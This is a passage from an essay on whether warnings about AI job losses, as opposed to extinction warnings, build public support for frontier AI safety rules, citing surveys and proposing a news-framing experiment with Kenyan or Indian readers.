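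People who want the public to have more influence at the UN are still asking for a formal way to participate. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies) describes a submission to the July 2026 global dialogue that called for a commitment to build public participation into AI governance. No study seems to have shown that a change in Kenyan, Nigerian or Indian public opinion about AI led to a change in the government's position.

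### Would warnings about jobs do better?

If extinction warnings don't mobilise people, campaigners could talk about more immediate concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this idea in October 2025 with 1,063 people, all in the United States. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

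Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest it ranked low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an unprecedented danger to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test did not measure the reasons for the ranking.

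A forced ranking only compares messages with each other, so it can't show whether any of them works. The extinction message could come last even if all six were effective. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and such predictions are unreliable. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, almost 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on AI and automation, but only about 3% did.

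The result is still useful because the test's designers want the public to press for policies against AI's most severe risks and had no wish to dismiss extinction. They think everyday concerns are a better way to build that pressure. They expect people who worry about jobs or children to make AI politically important and create "policy demand" for broader safety measures. If they are right, when a local journalist in Africa or India turns a warning about superintelligence into one about jobs, support for AI rules in general should grow, including rules for frontier systems.

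Some evidence from the Global South makes this believable. In the Melbourne study, job loss was the top concern, or tied for first, in Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa. People in emerging economies were also more likely than those in advanced ones to say they had experienced or seen job losses from AI (46% to 34%). *Built on Shared Knowledge*, another international survey, by the Collective Intelligence Project, found that six in ten respondents knew somebody who had lost a job to automation. Stories about jobs can build on these experiences in a way that stories about extinction can't.

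The rival prediction is that concern about jobs will not spread to frontier safety, which will still have no public support. Readers will ask for training, better schools or unemployment benefits, and their government will announce a skills programme. Supporters of international limits might even be worse off, because a minister could then say that the government has responded to people's fears about AI.

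The Americans in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to political action, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Nigerian posts that present a tech skill as a means of survival express a similar attitude. Nigerians have less reason to think of political action than Americans, who can write to a member of Congress with some power over AI companies.

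Other results also support the narrower prediction. Battiston and colleagues' statement about job losses made more people want politicians to act, but it raised support for regulation, redistribution and education about as much as the optimistic statement did. It also had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. In Lundgren and Tallberg's workplace questions, people had no clear preference between rules from governments and rules from firms, and only a modest preference for international rules. Their preference for international rules was stronger for warfare. A story about autonomous weapons might therefore do more than one about call centres to persuade readers that a treaty is needed.

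The second prediction seems more likely to be right about support for frontier safety specifically, while the first could be right about support for some kind of government action. Neither has been tested fairly. The policies that Battiston and colleagues offered were mostly domestic, such as a tax on robots, and none was an agreement to limit frontier AI, so the survey couldn't measure support for one.

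Hopeful coverage, which is common in African newspapers, could also affect support. In the same experiment, the optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points and willingness to sign a petition by about three points. Even the balanced statement lowered willingness to sign, by 3.5 points. If Nigerians react as the Americans, Germans and Italians in the experiment did, frequent company announcements could offset part of the effect of occasional warnings.

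### An experiment with Kenyan or Indian readers

A study could test the two predictions by randomly giving people different versions of the same local news report. Dario Amodei would be a convenient subject because he has warned about both job losses and loss of control, so the speaker could stay the same. With Kenyan readers, the versions might be:

1. a report about loss of control, with no remedy;
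2. the same report, with a proposal for an international agreement that could delay powerful models until outside experts have tested them;
3. a report about office jobs, with no remedy;
4. the jobs report, with the same international proposal;
5. the jobs report, with advice to learn AI skills;
6. an unrelated report of the same length, for comparison.

Comparing the second and fourth versions would show whether the kind of danger matters when the remedy is the same. Comparing the fourth and fifth would show the effect of a journalist replacing a demand on governments with advice to readers. Existing message tests can't separate these effects, because an article about jobs usually changes both the danger and the remedy.

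The questions afterwards should ask what readers remember, then what they believe, then how important they think the issue is. Readers should then divide a fixed government budget between training, domestic regulation and work on an international testing agreement. Another question should ask whether they would support that agreement if it had a drawback, such as Kenya getting new models a year later. Giving readers the chance to send a real message to a member of parliament would measure action better than asking what they intend to do.

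To detect a difference of five percentage points reliably, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 9,000 per country. They should interview some of them face to face in Swahili or Hindi, reading the report aloud where necessary, and question everyone again two months later. If only about a quarter returned, as in Battiston and colleagues' follow-up, the second round could reliably detect only differences of ten points or more, so it would be worth paying people to come back.

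The results would favor the broader prediction if the jobs report with the international proposal increased support for the testing agreement about as much as the report on loss of control did. If the jobs reports mainly led respondents to move money into the training budget, that would favor the narrower prediction. Both predictions could be wrong, for example if every report changed respondents' answers on the day but had no effect two months later.

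Reading one article is also a poor substitute for following the news for months. A Nairobi news site could randomly assign willing newsletter subscribers to different versions of its AI stories for six months, then survey them alongside subscribers who had received no AI stories. These subscribers would be better educated and more interested in news than most Kenyans, but they would read at home and could skip stories, as they normally do.
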